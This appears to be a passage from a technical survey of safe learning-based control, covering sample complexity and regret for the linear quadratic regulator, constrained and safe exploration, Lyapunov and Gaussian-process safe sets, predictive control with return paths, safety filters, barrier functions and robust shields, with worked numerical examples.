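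In one respect, language models are easier to train safely than robots. An unsafe response during training usually goes to a scoring model instead of a user, so it does little or no harm. The risk comes with deployment, and developers can estimate the rate of harmful responses beforehand by asking people to judge a random sample of the trained model's responses. If raters find nothing harmful in 300 responses, the rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This estimate depends on the raters' standards and applies only to prompts like those in the sample, so it does not cover users who search for prompts that produce harmful responses.

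## How much data can replace the missing model in a linear system?

For the small system $x' = ax + u + w$, the engineer assumed that $a$ lies between 0.9 and 1.3. An engineer who can run the system and measure its state exactly can get such an interval from data. Suppose the disturbance is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The engineer starts the system at rest, applies a random input with the same standard deviation, and records the transition that follows. After about 48 such runs, the least-squares estimate of $a$ is within 0.2 of the true value with 95 per cent confidence. With inputs three times as large, about ten runs are enough, because the state moves further relative to the noise.

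With $n$ state variables and $p$ inputs, the system becomes $x' = Ax + Bu + w$, where the matrices $A$ and $B$ contain $n(n+p)$ unknown numbers. The task is again the linear quadratic regulator, which minimizes the average of $x^\top Q x + u^\top R u$ per step. If $A$ and $B$ were known, a standard formula would give the optimal controller, so any difficulty comes from not knowing them.

### Fit, bound, robustify

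*On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) combines statistics with robust control in three steps. First, the engineer runs the system $N$ times from rest with random inputs and picks the matrices $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ that predict the recorded transitions with the smallest squared error.

The second step is to bound the error of this fit. Let $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_u$ be the standard deviations of the noise and the inputs, and measure the size of a matrix by how much it can stretch a vector. If $N$ is large enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

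$$\|\hat B - B\| \le 16 \cdot \frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_u} \cdot \sqrt{(n+2p)\,\log(36/\delta)\,/\,N}$$

The bound for $A$ has the same form, but the spread of the state in its least excited direction replaces $\sigma_u$. The proof uses only the last transition of each run because transitions within a run depend on one another.

The constant makes this bound too loose to use directly. For three states, three inputs, equal noise and input, and $\delta = 0.05$, it requires about 1.5 million runs to guarantee an error in $B$ below 0.1. A second bound, which the engineer computes from the recorded data, requires just under 5,000. In their experiments, Dean and colleagues use a bootstrap instead. They generate 2,000 artificial data sets from the fitted model, refit the model to each one, and take the 95th percentile of the errors as their estimate. This estimate was about twice the true error, which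 is close enough to be useful, but they suggest using the proven bounds for safety-critical systems.

In the third step, the engineer looks for the controller with the lowest worst-case cost over all matrices within these error bounds. This is the min-max problem of robust control, with an uncertainty set that comes from data. The exact problem is intractable, so Dean and colleagues solve a slightly conservative version. Their method, system level synthesis, optimises how the closed loop responds to each disturbance and then derives the controller from those responses. The responses obey linear equations, so the search is convex and a computer can do it efficiently.

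By the small-gain theorem, the true system is stable if the gain $g$ around the loop through the model error is below 1. The square root of the system's cost is then at most $1/(1-g)$ times what the fitted model predicts. In the small system with $k = 1.1$ and an uncertainty of 0.2, $g$ is 0.2 and the factor is 1.25.

Together, the three steps give a bound on the price of not knowing the model:

$$\frac{\hat J - J_\star}{J_\star} \le C\,\sqrt{\frac{(n+p)\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

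Here $\hat J$ is the cost of the learned controller on the true system and $J_\star$ is the lowest cost possible with $A$ and $B$ known. As before, $n$ and $p$ count the states and inputs, $N$ is the number of runs, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The factor $C$ depends on the system, the cost weights, the noise and the length of the runs. Halving the gap takes four times as many runs, while lowering $\delta$ from 5 per cent to 0.01 per cent takes only about three times as many.

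$C$ is large when the system is hard to control or hard to excite. Systems that are harder to control tend to be easier to excite. A heavily damped system is easy to control, but its state barely moves, so $A$ is hard to estimate. An unstable system amplifies every input, which makes it easy to estimate but hard to control.

The bound also holds only above a minimum $N$ that depends on the unknown system, so an engineer cannot use it to decide beforehand how many runs to make. In the third step, the optimisation may have no solution if the error bounds are still too wide, in which case the engineer knows that more data are needed.

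### Three heat sources and a double integrator

Recht tests these ideas on a simplified data centre with three heat sources in a row, each with its own cooling device. The state consists of the three temperatures, measured from their desired values, and each source warms itself and its neighbours a little:

$$\begin{aligned} x_1' &= 1.01\,x_1 + 0.01\,x_2 + u_1 + w_1 \\ x_2' &= 1.01\,x_2 + 0.01\,(x_1 + x_3) + u_2 + w_2 \\ x_3' &= 1.01\,x_3 + 0.01\,x_2 + u_3 + w_3 \end{aligned}$$

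The cost weights are $Q = I$ and $R = 1000\,I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

Without cooling, a deviation in which all three sources are too warm grows by up to 2.4 per cent per step. Because the large $R$ heavily penalizes cooling power, the optimal controller uses little of it, which makes model errors dangerous. Suppose the growth factor estimated from the data is 0.98 when the true factor is 1.024. The estimated model then predicts that the deviation will shrink without cooling, so the controller uses a gain of only 0.017, and the real deviation keeps growing by 0.7 per cent per step.

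Dean and colleagues report how often this happens. They use the same dynamics with $Q = 0.001\,I$ and $R = I$, which give the same optimal controller because only the ratio of the weights matters. After 60 runs of six steps each, with noise as strong as the inputs, the controller designed as if the estimated model were exact stabilised the true system in about 80 of 100 repetitions. In the other 20 or so it failed, and the design procedure gave no warning. If the error bounds supplied to the robust procedure cover the actual error, it either returns a controller that stabilises the true system or reports that the uncertainty is too large.

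Robustness reduced performance. The controller that treated the fitted model as exact often had a lower cost than the robust one when it did stabilise the system. A variant of the robust design minimises the cost on the fitted model, subject only to keeping every model in the set stable. Its cost was nearly a factor of ten lower than the standard robust design's, although Dean and colleagues could not prove a bound on it. This suggests that much of the performance loss came from optimising a pessimistic bound on the cost, and not from requiring stability.

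Model-free methods did far worse on the heat sources, even when Recht ran them for up to 5,000 iterations, ten times the maximum in the model-based comparison. Least-squares policy iteration, which fits a quadratic $Q$ function and then improves the policy, did worse than random search over controller gains. Recht thinks this is because it needs a stabilising controller at every iteration and a carefully tuned discount factor. He considers the failures to stabilise more serious than the amount of data the methods need.

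The same methods perform much better on a double integrator, which models the position and velocity of a mass pushed by a force. One ten-step run gave estimates correct to three digits, and a controller designed as if they were exact was nearly optimal. Least-squares policy iteration did as well with the same ten samples, but policy gradient needed thousands of times as many.

Noise explains much of the contrast. In the double integrator, the noise's standard deviation was a hundredth of the input's, whereas Dean and colleagues made the two equal for the heat sources. The required $N$ in the error bound above grows with $(\sigma_w/\sigma_u)^2$, so a hundredfold difference in noise changes the number of runs by a factor of 10,000. The double integrator shows only that trusting the estimate works when the data are nearly noiseless, so ten samples may not be enough when there is more noise.

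Results from two small linear systems can't settle the dispute between model-based and model-free learning. But Recht's comparison was fair in one respect, because he restricted the policy-search methods to linear controllers, just as he restricted the model-based methods to linear models.

### When trusting the estimate is enough

The failures on the heat sources came from limited data. With more data, ignoring the uncertainty turns out to be the better strategy, and a single heat source shows why. Let the true factor be $a = 1.01$, keep the cost $x^2 + 1000u^2$, and compute the optimal gain for a wrong estimate of $a$:

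| Estimate of $a$ | Extra cost on the true system |
|---|---|
| 1.005 | 1.7% |
| 1.00 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 36% |
| 0.95 | infinite, because the loop is unstable |
| 1.07 | 95% |

Doubling the error from 0.005 to 0.01 roughly quadruples the extra cost. The cost is a smooth function with its minimum at the optimal gain, so a small error in the gain has only a second-order effect. Larger errors raise the cost far more, and their direction matters. Underestimating $a$ by 0.06 makes the loop unstable and the cost infinite, while overestimating it by 0.06 roughly doubles the cost. A robust controller avoids the infinite cost by keeping the loop stable even if $a$ is at the upper end of the interval.

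*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves this pattern in general. If the estimates of $A$ and $B$ are within $\varepsilon$ of the true values, the controller that treats them as exact has an extra cost of order $\varepsilon^2$, compared with a bound of order $\varepsilon$ for the robust controller. Since $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, the extra cost shrinks like $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$.

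The faster rate applies only when $\varepsilon$ is already small, and the trusting controller needs a much smaller error than the robust one to guarantee stability. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness is important at moderate uncertainty, which agrees with the heat-source experiments. One version of their bound grows with the fifteenth power of a number that measures the size of the system's matrices, so the error may need to be very small.

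They prove a similar result for LQG control, where the controller gets only noisy measurements. This is consistent with Doyle's counterexample, in which an optimal LQG controller tolerates almost no model error. The largest $\varepsilon$ the theorem permits can depend on the system, and in Doyle's family of systems it shrinks towards zero. Enough data would still produce a good controller there, but the engineer might need an enormous amount.

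So far the engineer has collected data first and controlled the system afterwards. A learner that has to do both in one uninterrupted run is usually judged by its regret, the extra cost it accumulates over $T$ steps compared with the optimal controller:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t\right) - T J_\star$$

To keep learning, the controller adds random test inputs with variance $s^2$. Over $T$ steps, these inputs add about $T s^2$ to the regret and reduce the model error to about $1/(s\sqrt{T})$. With a robust controller, the error adds regret in proportion to its size at each step, or $\sqrt{T}/s$ in total. The best choice is $s^2 = T^{-1/3}$, which gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. With a controller designed as if the estimated model were exact, the added regret is proportional to the squared error and totals only $1/s^2$. The best choice is then $s^2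 = T^{-1/2}$, which gives regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the regret is 10,000 with the robust controller and 1,000 with the other.

No learner can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ regret in general. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, ruled out the logarithmic regret that some researchers had hoped for and that is achievable in many simpler problems with similarly curved costs. Their proof extends the difficulty of separating $a$ from $b$ under a fixed law. Any sufficiently regular system has others near it that behave identically under its optimal controller $u = Kx$ but need different controllers. A learner has to depart from $K$ to tell them apart, and each departure adds to its regret.

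They also show that treating the estimate as correct and adding random inputs achieves the optimal rate, $\sqrt{p^2 n T}$ up to logarithmic factors, including its dependence on the size of the system. The bound by Mania and colleagues has $(n+p)^3$ in place of $p^2 n$, so for a system with 100 states and one input, the new guarantee is about 100 times tighter. Elaborate exploration strategies, which are essential in many reinforcement learning problems, therefore gain little here, because an experiment anywhere in the state space of a linear system is informative about the dynamics everywhere else.

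### Limits that hold during learning

Regret adds up costs regardless of when they occur. A learner could have a regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and still exceed a temperature limit many times in its first hour. *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Tu and colleagues, 2019; first circulated in 2018) requires the learner to keep the state and input within fixed limits from the start. The method therefore bounds the test inputs and uses a robust controller that treats them as an additional disturbance.

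In the small system, let $a$ lie within $r$ of 1.1, let $|w| \le 0.1$ again, and ignore limits on the input. The learner applies $u = -1.1x + \eta$, where $\eta$ is a random test input of size at most $h$. Then

$$|x'| \le r|x| + 0.1 + h$$

so the state stays within the limit $|x| \le 1$ if $h \le 0.9 - r$. With $r = 0.8$, the test inputs can be no larger than 0.1. Once the data have reduced $r$ to 0.2, they can be as large as 0.7, and learning speeds up. The learner thus earns the freedom to experiment by experimenting cautiously first.

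Dean and colleagues compute such a controller for systems with several states, again with system level synthesis. Any solution the computation finds is a certificate of safety. Their example is a double integrator with states limited to ±8 and inputs to ±4. Even with coarse initial estimates of $A$ and $B$, with errors of 0.1, there is room for test inputs of up to 0.5. They also measure how much the safety margins raise the control cost, and find an abrupt change. Their benchmark controller does not exist for model errors of 0.05 or more, but is nearly optimal for errors of 0.03 or less. A little more data can therefore make a guarantee possible with almost no increase in control cost.

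This method computes its final controller after collecting the data. If a learner instead improves its policy while collecting data, switching between two safe policies can be unsafe. For example, let $a$ be exactly 1.1, with limits $|x| \le 1$ and $|u| \le 0.5$. Starting from rest, the law $u = -0.2x$ keeps the state within 1 and the input within 0.2, while $u = -1.1x$ keeps them within 0.1 and 0.11. But if the learner switches from the first law to the second when $x = 1$, the input becomes −1.1, which violates the input limit.

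The solution in *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) is to change the policy slowly. After each model update, the learner computes the set of policies that are safe for every model it still considers possible. The old policy may lie outside this new set, so the learner first moves in small steps to a policy in both the old and new sets, and from there to the new policy. A safety margin covers the effect of each step. The inputs always stay within their limits, and the states stay within theirs throughout the run with a probability the designer chooses.

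The regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. In each stretch of $T$ steps, the learner adds test inputs for about $T^{2/3}$ steps, which reduces the model error to about $T^{-1/3}$. It adds none in the remaining steps, but the error forces it to keep a margin from the limits. Without limits, a small error has only a second-order effect because the cost is flat at the best policy. When the best policy runs along a limit, the cost is not flat there, and keeping a margin raises the cost per step in proportion to the margin's width. Over $T$ steps, this adds up to $T \cdot T^{-1/3} = T^{2/3}$.

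*Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025) reduces the regret to $\sqrt{T}$ for systems with a single state and a single input. Its limits apply to the expected next state $ax + bu$. This is equivalent to a hard limit on the state itself if the noise is bounded, but with unbounded noise the actual state can still exceed any limit.

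The benchmark for the learner is the best "truncated" linear controller, which applies $u = -Kx$ unless the expected next state would be outside the limits, in which case it aims exactly at the limit. It can also handle limits that are tighter on one side than the other, whereas an ordinary linear controller handles them badly because it is symmetric. Truncation makes learning easier because the controller switches between two different straight-line laws, and data from both are enough to separate $a$ from $b$ without any test inputs. The learner therefore gets more information from ordinary operation when the limits matter and safety margins hurt performance. When the limits hardly matter, the problem is almost the unconstrained one, for which $\sqrt{T}$ regret was already achievable.

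### Scaling back an optimistic policy

In April 2026, Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh achieved $\sqrt{T}$ regret for any number of states and inputs, under chance constraints that apply at each step (*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic...*).

Under a fixed linear policy with Gaussian noise, the state and input settle into a Gaussian distribution around zero, and a chance constraint becomes a limit on variance. For example, $x \le 1$ holds with probability 0.99 if the standard deviation of $x$ is at most 0.43 (a variance of at most 0.185). The expected cost is also a simple sum of variances and covariances. The learner can therefore choose a covariance matrix for the system and then derive a policy that produces it.

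Whenever it has gathered enough new data, the learner first computes an optimistic matrix. This is the cheapest one that satisfies the limits under relaxed equations, which allow for any model within the estimation error. Optimism keeps the learner from overlooking a good policy because of a pessimistic estimate. But the true system may be less favourable, so the optimistic policy might break the limits. The learner therefore also estimates the covariance matrix of a policy that it knows to be safe, and mixes the two:

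$$\Sigma = \phi\,\Sigma_{\text{optimistic}} + (1-\phi)\,\Sigma_{\text{safe}}$$

The learner picks the largest $\phi$ between 0 and 1 for which the variance plus a margin for model error stays within the limit. Suppose the optimistic policy has a variance of 0.18 and a margin of 0.05, and the safe policy has a variance of 0.06 and a margin of 0.01. The totals are 0.23 and 0.07, so with a limit of 0.185 the learner can set $\phi$ to about 0.72. Once more data have reduced the margins to 0.005 and 0.001, it can set $\phi$ to 1 and use the optimistic policy in full.

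The learner then moves gradually towards the new matrix, because the variance of the actual state lags behind a change of policy. Hutchinson and colleagues prove that the limits hold at every step with the required probability, and that the scaling back adds only about $\sqrt{T}$ to the regret in total.

The improvement from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$ comes with a weaker safety guarantee. Li and colleagues keep the state within its limits for the whole run with high probability, while a chance constraint that holds with 99 per cent probability at each step permits an average of 10,000 violations in a million steps. For hard limits in several dimensions, $T^{2/3}$ was still the best rate that Hutchinson and colleagues could cite. They also leave open whether a learner that treats its estimate as correct could reach $\sqrt{T}$ under constraints.

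### What it costs to start without a stabilising controller

Obtaining the safe policy in that mixture takes prior knowledge of the kind that safe exploration requires in general. Hutchinson and colleagues assume that the learner starts with a linear controller that stabilises the true system and satisfies the limits with a margin. Li and colleagues assume a known set of models, one controller that stabilises all of them, and the existence of a policy that strictly satisfies the limits. Dean and colleagues compute their initial safe controller, but they need initial estimates with known error bounds and have to assume that the computation succeeds.

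Even without limits on the state, much of the work on regret assumes a known stabilising controller, including, according to Hutchinson and colleagues, Simchowitz and Foster's paper. In 2021, Xinyi Chen and Elad Hazan proved in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* that without such a controller, any learner's regret in a single uninterrupted run can grow exponentially with the size of the system, even without noise. They also gave an algorithm that incurs exponential regret at the start and then regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

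A simple system shows where the exponential comes from. Let $A$ double the length of every state vector and turn it by an unknown rotation in $n$ dimensions. The system has no noise, and the learner can push every state variable directly, so $B = I$. Someone who knows $A$ can bring the state to zero in one step. The learner knows only what $A$ does to the directions it has already visited. The new state generally has a part outside these directions. $A$ doubles the length of this part and turns it in a direction the learner cannot predict, so the learner cannot cancel it.

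The growth eventually stops because some of the result falls into directions the learner already knows. But averaged over all rotations, the squared length of the unfamiliar part at least doubles on each of roughly the first $n/3$ steps, whatever the learner does. With 30 state variables, this average grows at least a thousandfold in ten steps, and with 300 it grows by a factor of at least $10^{30}$ in a hundred steps. For every learner, there is some rotation that produces at least this much growth.

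The exponential cost disappears if the system can be reset to zero. For each state variable in turn, the learner pushes the variable to 1, observes the next step, and asks for a reset. After $n$ runs of two steps it knows $A$ completely, and the norm of the state has never exceeded 2. The heat-source experiments also relied on resets, with runs of six steps that ended before the temperatures could grow much. A known stabilising controller makes resets unnecessary, since it keeps the state bounded while the learner adds small test inputs for as long as it needs.

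## How can a learner stay safe when the unknown system is nonlinear?

In a nonlinear system, experiments near the operating point may not show how the system behaves far away from it, as they would in a linear system. For example, a pendulum that is easy to balance near the upright position may be impossible to recover once it tilts 40 degrees, and measurements near the top might not show this. The learner has to extend its knowledge outwards into states it has never visited.

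In most methods, the designer supplies an initial safe controller and a small set of states in which it works. The learner gathers data in this safe set and fits a model with error bars. It adds a state to the set only if the system would stay safe from that state under every model within the error bars, and then gathers more data in the larger set.

To see this in numbers, add an unknown function $g$ to the small system and drop the disturbance:

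$$x' = 1.1x + g(x) + u$$

The law $u = -1.1x$ leaves $x' = g(x)$. Suppose the designer knows that $g(0) = 0$, that the slope of $g$ never exceeds 2 between −1 and 1, and that the law works for $|x| \le 0.2$. In truth $g(x) = x^2$, so states below 1 shrink towards zero and states above 1 run away, but the learner doesn't know this. From rest, an input of 0.2 puts the state at 0.2, and the law then takes it to 0.04. This reveals $g(0.2) = 0.04$, and with the slope bound it follows that

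$$|g(x)| \le 0.04 + 2(x - 0.2) \quad \text{for } x \ge 0.2$$

The right-hand side is smaller than $x$ as long as $x$ is below 0.36. After the same experiment at −0.2, the safe set therefore extends from −0.36 to 0.36. Three more rounds extend it to 0.59, 0.83 and 0.97 on both sides, and it never passes the true limit of 1. The learner reasons about the worst case, as in robust control, but the set of functions it considers shrinks with every measurement.

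### Gaussian processes and Lyapunov functions

Gaussian processes give more flexible error bars than a slope bound does. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values of $g$ at two points are related. From the data, the Gaussian process gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ at every state, and the learner treats every function within $\beta\sigma$ of the mean as possible. With a common kernel whose standard deviation and length scale are both 1, a single exact measurement leaves a standard deviation of about 0.1 at a distance of 0.1 and about 0.8 at a distance of 1. With $\beta = 2$, the error bars near the measurement match those from a slope bound of 2, but they level off at ±2 farther away.

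*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) combines such error bars with Lyapunov functions. The method assumes that the system is deterministic, that it equals a known prior model plus an unknown error, and that the designer has a Lyapunov function $v$. If $v$ decreases everywhere in the set where $v \le c$, then every trajectory that starts in the set stays there and converges to the operating point. The learner looks for the largest $c$ for which $v$ decreases throughout the set under every model within the error bars.

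A computer can't check infinitely many states, so the algorithm checks a grid that has a point within a distance $\tau$ of every state. At each grid point it requires

$$v(\mu) + L_v\,\beta\sigma < v(x) - L\tau$$

The left-hand side is the highest value that $v$ could take after the next step, and $L_v$ bounds the slope of $v$. The margin $L\tau$ covers the states between the grid points, and $L$ bounds how fast the change in $v$ can vary. In the small system with $v = |x|$, $L$ is 3. Even a learner that knew $g$ exactly at the grid points could certify states only up to 0.82 with $\tau = 0.05$, and up to 0.97 with $\tau = 0.01$.

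The learner then takes a measurement at the state and action within the safe set where its model is most uncertain, and uses the result to update the model and the policy. With high probability, every safe set it computes lies inside the true one. After finitely many measurements, the computed set is also at least as large as the one an ideal learner could certify from the same start if it knew the effect on $v$ to a given accuracy.

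Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover from large angles. The prior model had too little mass and no friction, so the initial policy worked only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the learned neural-network policy had a much lower cost and a larger safe region. The estimated safe region still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen. The researchers used the value function as the Lyapunov function. This can fail when the value function is discounted, but the grid check would detect it. The practical version loses the guarantee on how far the safe set will grow.

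Safe learning for nonlinear systems still uses the invariant set from robust control, a region that the system's state cannot leave under any model in the uncertainty set. However, the uncertainty set is now an estimate.

### Always keeping a way back

Tube-based predictive control ends every plan in a region where a simple control law can keep the system safe indefinitely. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) kept this idea and computed the tube's width from a Gaussian process. An extended version, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), added a task to learn.

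At each step, the learner searches for a sequence of $T$ inputs that satisfies the limits and ends in the safe region of a backup controller. For each input, it computes an ellipsoid that contains the next state under every model within the error bars. If it finds a sequence, it applies the first input. If it finds none at the next step, it continues with the rest of the old sequence and then switches to the backup controller. The learner can therefore leave the safe region, but it always has a plan for getting back.

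The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system satisfies all its limits for the whole run. The proof is the induction from robust control, except that the ellipsoids are only as reliable as the error bars, so the worst-case bounds hold only with high probability.

The horizon $T$ matters because prediction errors compound. Suppose each prediction is accurate to 0.02 and the system can double an existing error at every step. The error can then reach 0.02, 0.06, 0.14 and 0.30 after one, two, three and four steps. If the safe region extends 0.2 to either side of its centre, even a plan aimed at the centre can be guaranteed safe for no more than three steps. In a simulated pendulum experiment, Koller and colleagues found that a longer horizon helped only up to a point. With $T = 1$ the learner could explore only states one step from the safe region, with $T = 4$ it gathered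 the most information, and with $T = 5$ it was too cautious.

A plan that is long enough to return to safety may be too short to judge how well an action serves the task. The extended method therefore plans two trajectories with the same first input, one for safety and a longer one for performance. In the test, a cart had to move along a rail and stop just before its end without letting a pole fall over. The comparison method used approximate chance constraints and had no return path. Each setting had 48 episodes:

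| Steps in the performance plan | Crashes, no return path | Crashes, return path | Final cost, no return path | Final cost, return path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

The costs are averages over episodes without a crash. With the longest plan, the return path prevented the crashes and barely increased the average cost. However, no crashes in 48 episodes is still compatible with a crash rate of up to 6 per cent. The backup controller came from a linearised version of the true system, so the experiment shows what the method can do with a good backup controller, but not how a designer would get one.

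### Filters that overrule the learner

A safety filter can work with any learning algorithm. The learner proposes an action, and the filter changes it only if necessary. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) bases its filter on reachability, the study of which states a system can be forced into. It treats safety as a game in which the controller keeps the system away from its limits and the disturbance pushes it towards them. The safety function $V(x)$ is the smallest distance from the limits that the system will reach if both sides play optimally from state $x$, and it is negative if the system will cross a limit. The learner may do anything while $V(x) > 0$. When $V(x)$ reaches 0, the filter applies the action that raises $V$ most under the worst-case disturbance.

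For a falling drone, $V$ depends on the braking distance. Suppose full thrust can slow the fall by 5 metres per second squared, but an unknown downward force may reduce this by up to 3. At a falling speed of 2 metres per second, the drone needs up to $2^2/(2 \cdot 2) = 1$ metre to stop, so the filter has to take over at that height. If the bound on the reduction estimated from flight data is only 1, half a metre is enough, and the learner can fly lower before the filter takes over. The worst-case game is the same as in robust control, but a Gaussian process estimates the bound on the disturbance from the data.

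In the experiments, a real quadrotor had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. It started learning in mid-air with an untrained controller and never crashed. The overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) points out that the safety analysis used only a simple point-mass model of the aircraft.

Barrier functions avoid solving the game. The designer picks a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and the filter limits how much of the remaining distance the system may use up in one step:

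$$h(x') \ge (1 - \eta)\,h(x)$$

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions...*, require this condition to hold for every next state within the error bars of a Gaussian process. At each step, a computer finds the smallest correction that makes the proposed action satisfy the condition.

In the small system, let the limit be $x \le 1$, so $h = 1 - x$, and let $\eta = 0.5$. At $x = 0.8$ the next state may be at most 0.9. If the model estimates $g(0.8) = 0.64$ with an error of up to 0.05, the condition is

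$$0.88 + 0.64 + u + 0.05 \le 0.9$$

so $u$ can be at most −0.67. If the learner proposes −0.5, the filter subtracts 0.17. A motor that can't go below −0.6 misses the condition by 0.07. The method then applies −0.6, and the guarantee weakens from $x \le 1$ to $x \le 1 + 0.07/0.5 = 1.14$, provided that the shortfall is never larger than 0.07 anywhere in the enlarged set.

A barrier function that the designer has merely guessed may not account for the actuator's limits. A position limit for a car, for example, does not include braking distance, so the brakes may be too weak to stop the car in time once the filter reacts. Reachability accounts for these limits when it computes $V$, but the computation is much harder. Barrier-function methods keep invariance and a one-step worst case from robust control, but get the model and its error bars from data. Cheng and colleagues report that their learner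 stayed safe throughout training on a pendulum and on a simulated car-following task.

A filter that ignores the task can also leave the learner stuck. In an example by Koller and colleagues, a system at position 0 can move left, stay or move right. Moving left would give the highest reward but is unsafe, moving right gives a smaller reward, and staying gives none. A learner that ignores the safety limits keeps choosing left, and the filter keeps replacing that choice with the nearest safe action, which is to stay, so the system never moves. Koller and colleagues avoid this by optimising performance and safety together, and Cheng and colleagues use the filter's corrections to guide the learner's exploration.

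### Shields for finite models

For systems with a finite number of states, the filter can be a shield, which lists the permitted actions. Most shields assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities relevant to safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces these probabilities with intervals estimated from sampled transitions, which makes the model a robust MDP.

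The shield starts with a budget $p$, the highest acceptable probability of ever breaking a safety rule. For each state, a version of the robust Bellman equation gives $\beta(s)$, an upper bound on the probability of a violation if the program acts as safely as possible from then on. Whenever the program chooses an action, it also assigns a new budget $v(s')$ to each possible next state. No new budget may be below $\beta(s')$, and the worst-case average of the new budgets may not exceed the current budget $y$:

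$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,v(s')\Big] \le y$$

Suppose a robot has a risk budget of 0.05, and a shortcut leads to a wet floor with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. On the wet floor, even the most careful policy breaks something with probability 0.2. In the worst case, the shortcut carries a risk of $0.3 \cdot 0.2 = 0.06$, which exceeds the budget. If the other route carries no risk, the shield allows the robot to take the shortcut at most five times out of six. A shield that used a single estimate of 0.2 would calculate a risk of 0.04 and always allow the shortcut, violating the safety requirement if the true probability were 0.3.

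Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield permits only policies that are safe for every model in the set. The intervals that define this set come from data. Under mild assumptions, the shield also excludes no safe policy that would earn noticeably more than the ones it permits. The method keeps robust control's worst-case requirement in full. It also keeps a form of invariance, because a program that has stayed within its budget can always continue to do so.

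The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world and Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action and an overall confidence level of 0.95. The robust shields met the safety requirement, while shields based on point estimates often failed with small and moderate samples. With too few samples, the intervals were so wide that no robust shield existed. Each configuration was evaluated on only 15 episodes for each of three random seeds, so the proof is stronger evidence for the exact safety level than the tests are.

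The samples came from a simulator, which can try dangerous actions without harm. On a real machine, somebody would have to collect them, and trying dangerous actions could cause harm. Samples also can't prove that a transition never happens. The remedy is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. With ten states, ten actions and a minimum of 1 per cent, if about 1,050 samples of one action all lead to the same state, that is enough to rule out a second outcome for that action.

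### Safe exploration in 2026

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, criticise the earlier Lyapunov method for requiring a grid and a reset after every time step. Their own method, SOOPER, starts from a safe but cautious policy, which may come from a simulator or from recorded data. At each step, the learner adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would still incur after the proposed action:

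$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d$$

If the sum is below the limit $d$, the learner takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy takes over. With a limit of 1, a cost so far of 0.3 and negligible discounting, the learner may act if the estimate is 0.5, but not if it is 0.8.

The estimate $Q_c$ comes from the learned model's mean plus a penalty for its uncertainty. The learner trains inside this model, where an episode ends as soon as the prior policy would take over. The learner then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the prior policy would still earn, which gives it an incentive to find actions that earn more without using up the cost limit. A bonus for uncertain states encourages exploration. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the limit on expected cost and the regret over $N$ episodes grows more slowly than $N$.

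The penalty in the theorem can be much larger than any possible cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$, four state variables, $\beta = 2$, noise of 0.1 and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the penalty is about 5,900 times the model's uncertainty. If that uncertainty is 0.001 at every step, the discounted penalties add up to nearly 600, while no policy's total discounted cost can exceed 100. The experiments use ensembles of neural networks instead of Gaussian processes, so the theorem doesn't directly cover them. In five repetitions on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, the method roughly doubled the reward of the prior policy and met the cost limit throughout training.

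In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) replace the penalty with a finite set of models. The learner draws $M$ complete functions from the Gaussian process and clips each one to the current error bars as data come in. A policy must meet a slightly stricter cost limit under all $M$ models. If at least one model is close enough to the real system, the policy is also safe on that system.

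The learner picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that visit enough uncertain states. When no safe policy does, there is little left to learn and the algorithm stops. Vignola and colleagues prove that it stops after finitely many episodes.

Their sufficient number of samples is

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\big(1 - e^{-d_x(B^2/2 + \varphi)}\big)}$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $B$ bounds the complexity of the unknown function, and $\varphi$ grows as the required accuracy increases. With $B = 2$, $\varphi = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, one state variable requires about 3,300 models and four require more than four trillion. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer models suffice in practice. In simulation, their method met the cost limit in every episode, while a version that used only the mean model broke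 it on both tasks. The race car showed a similar difference.

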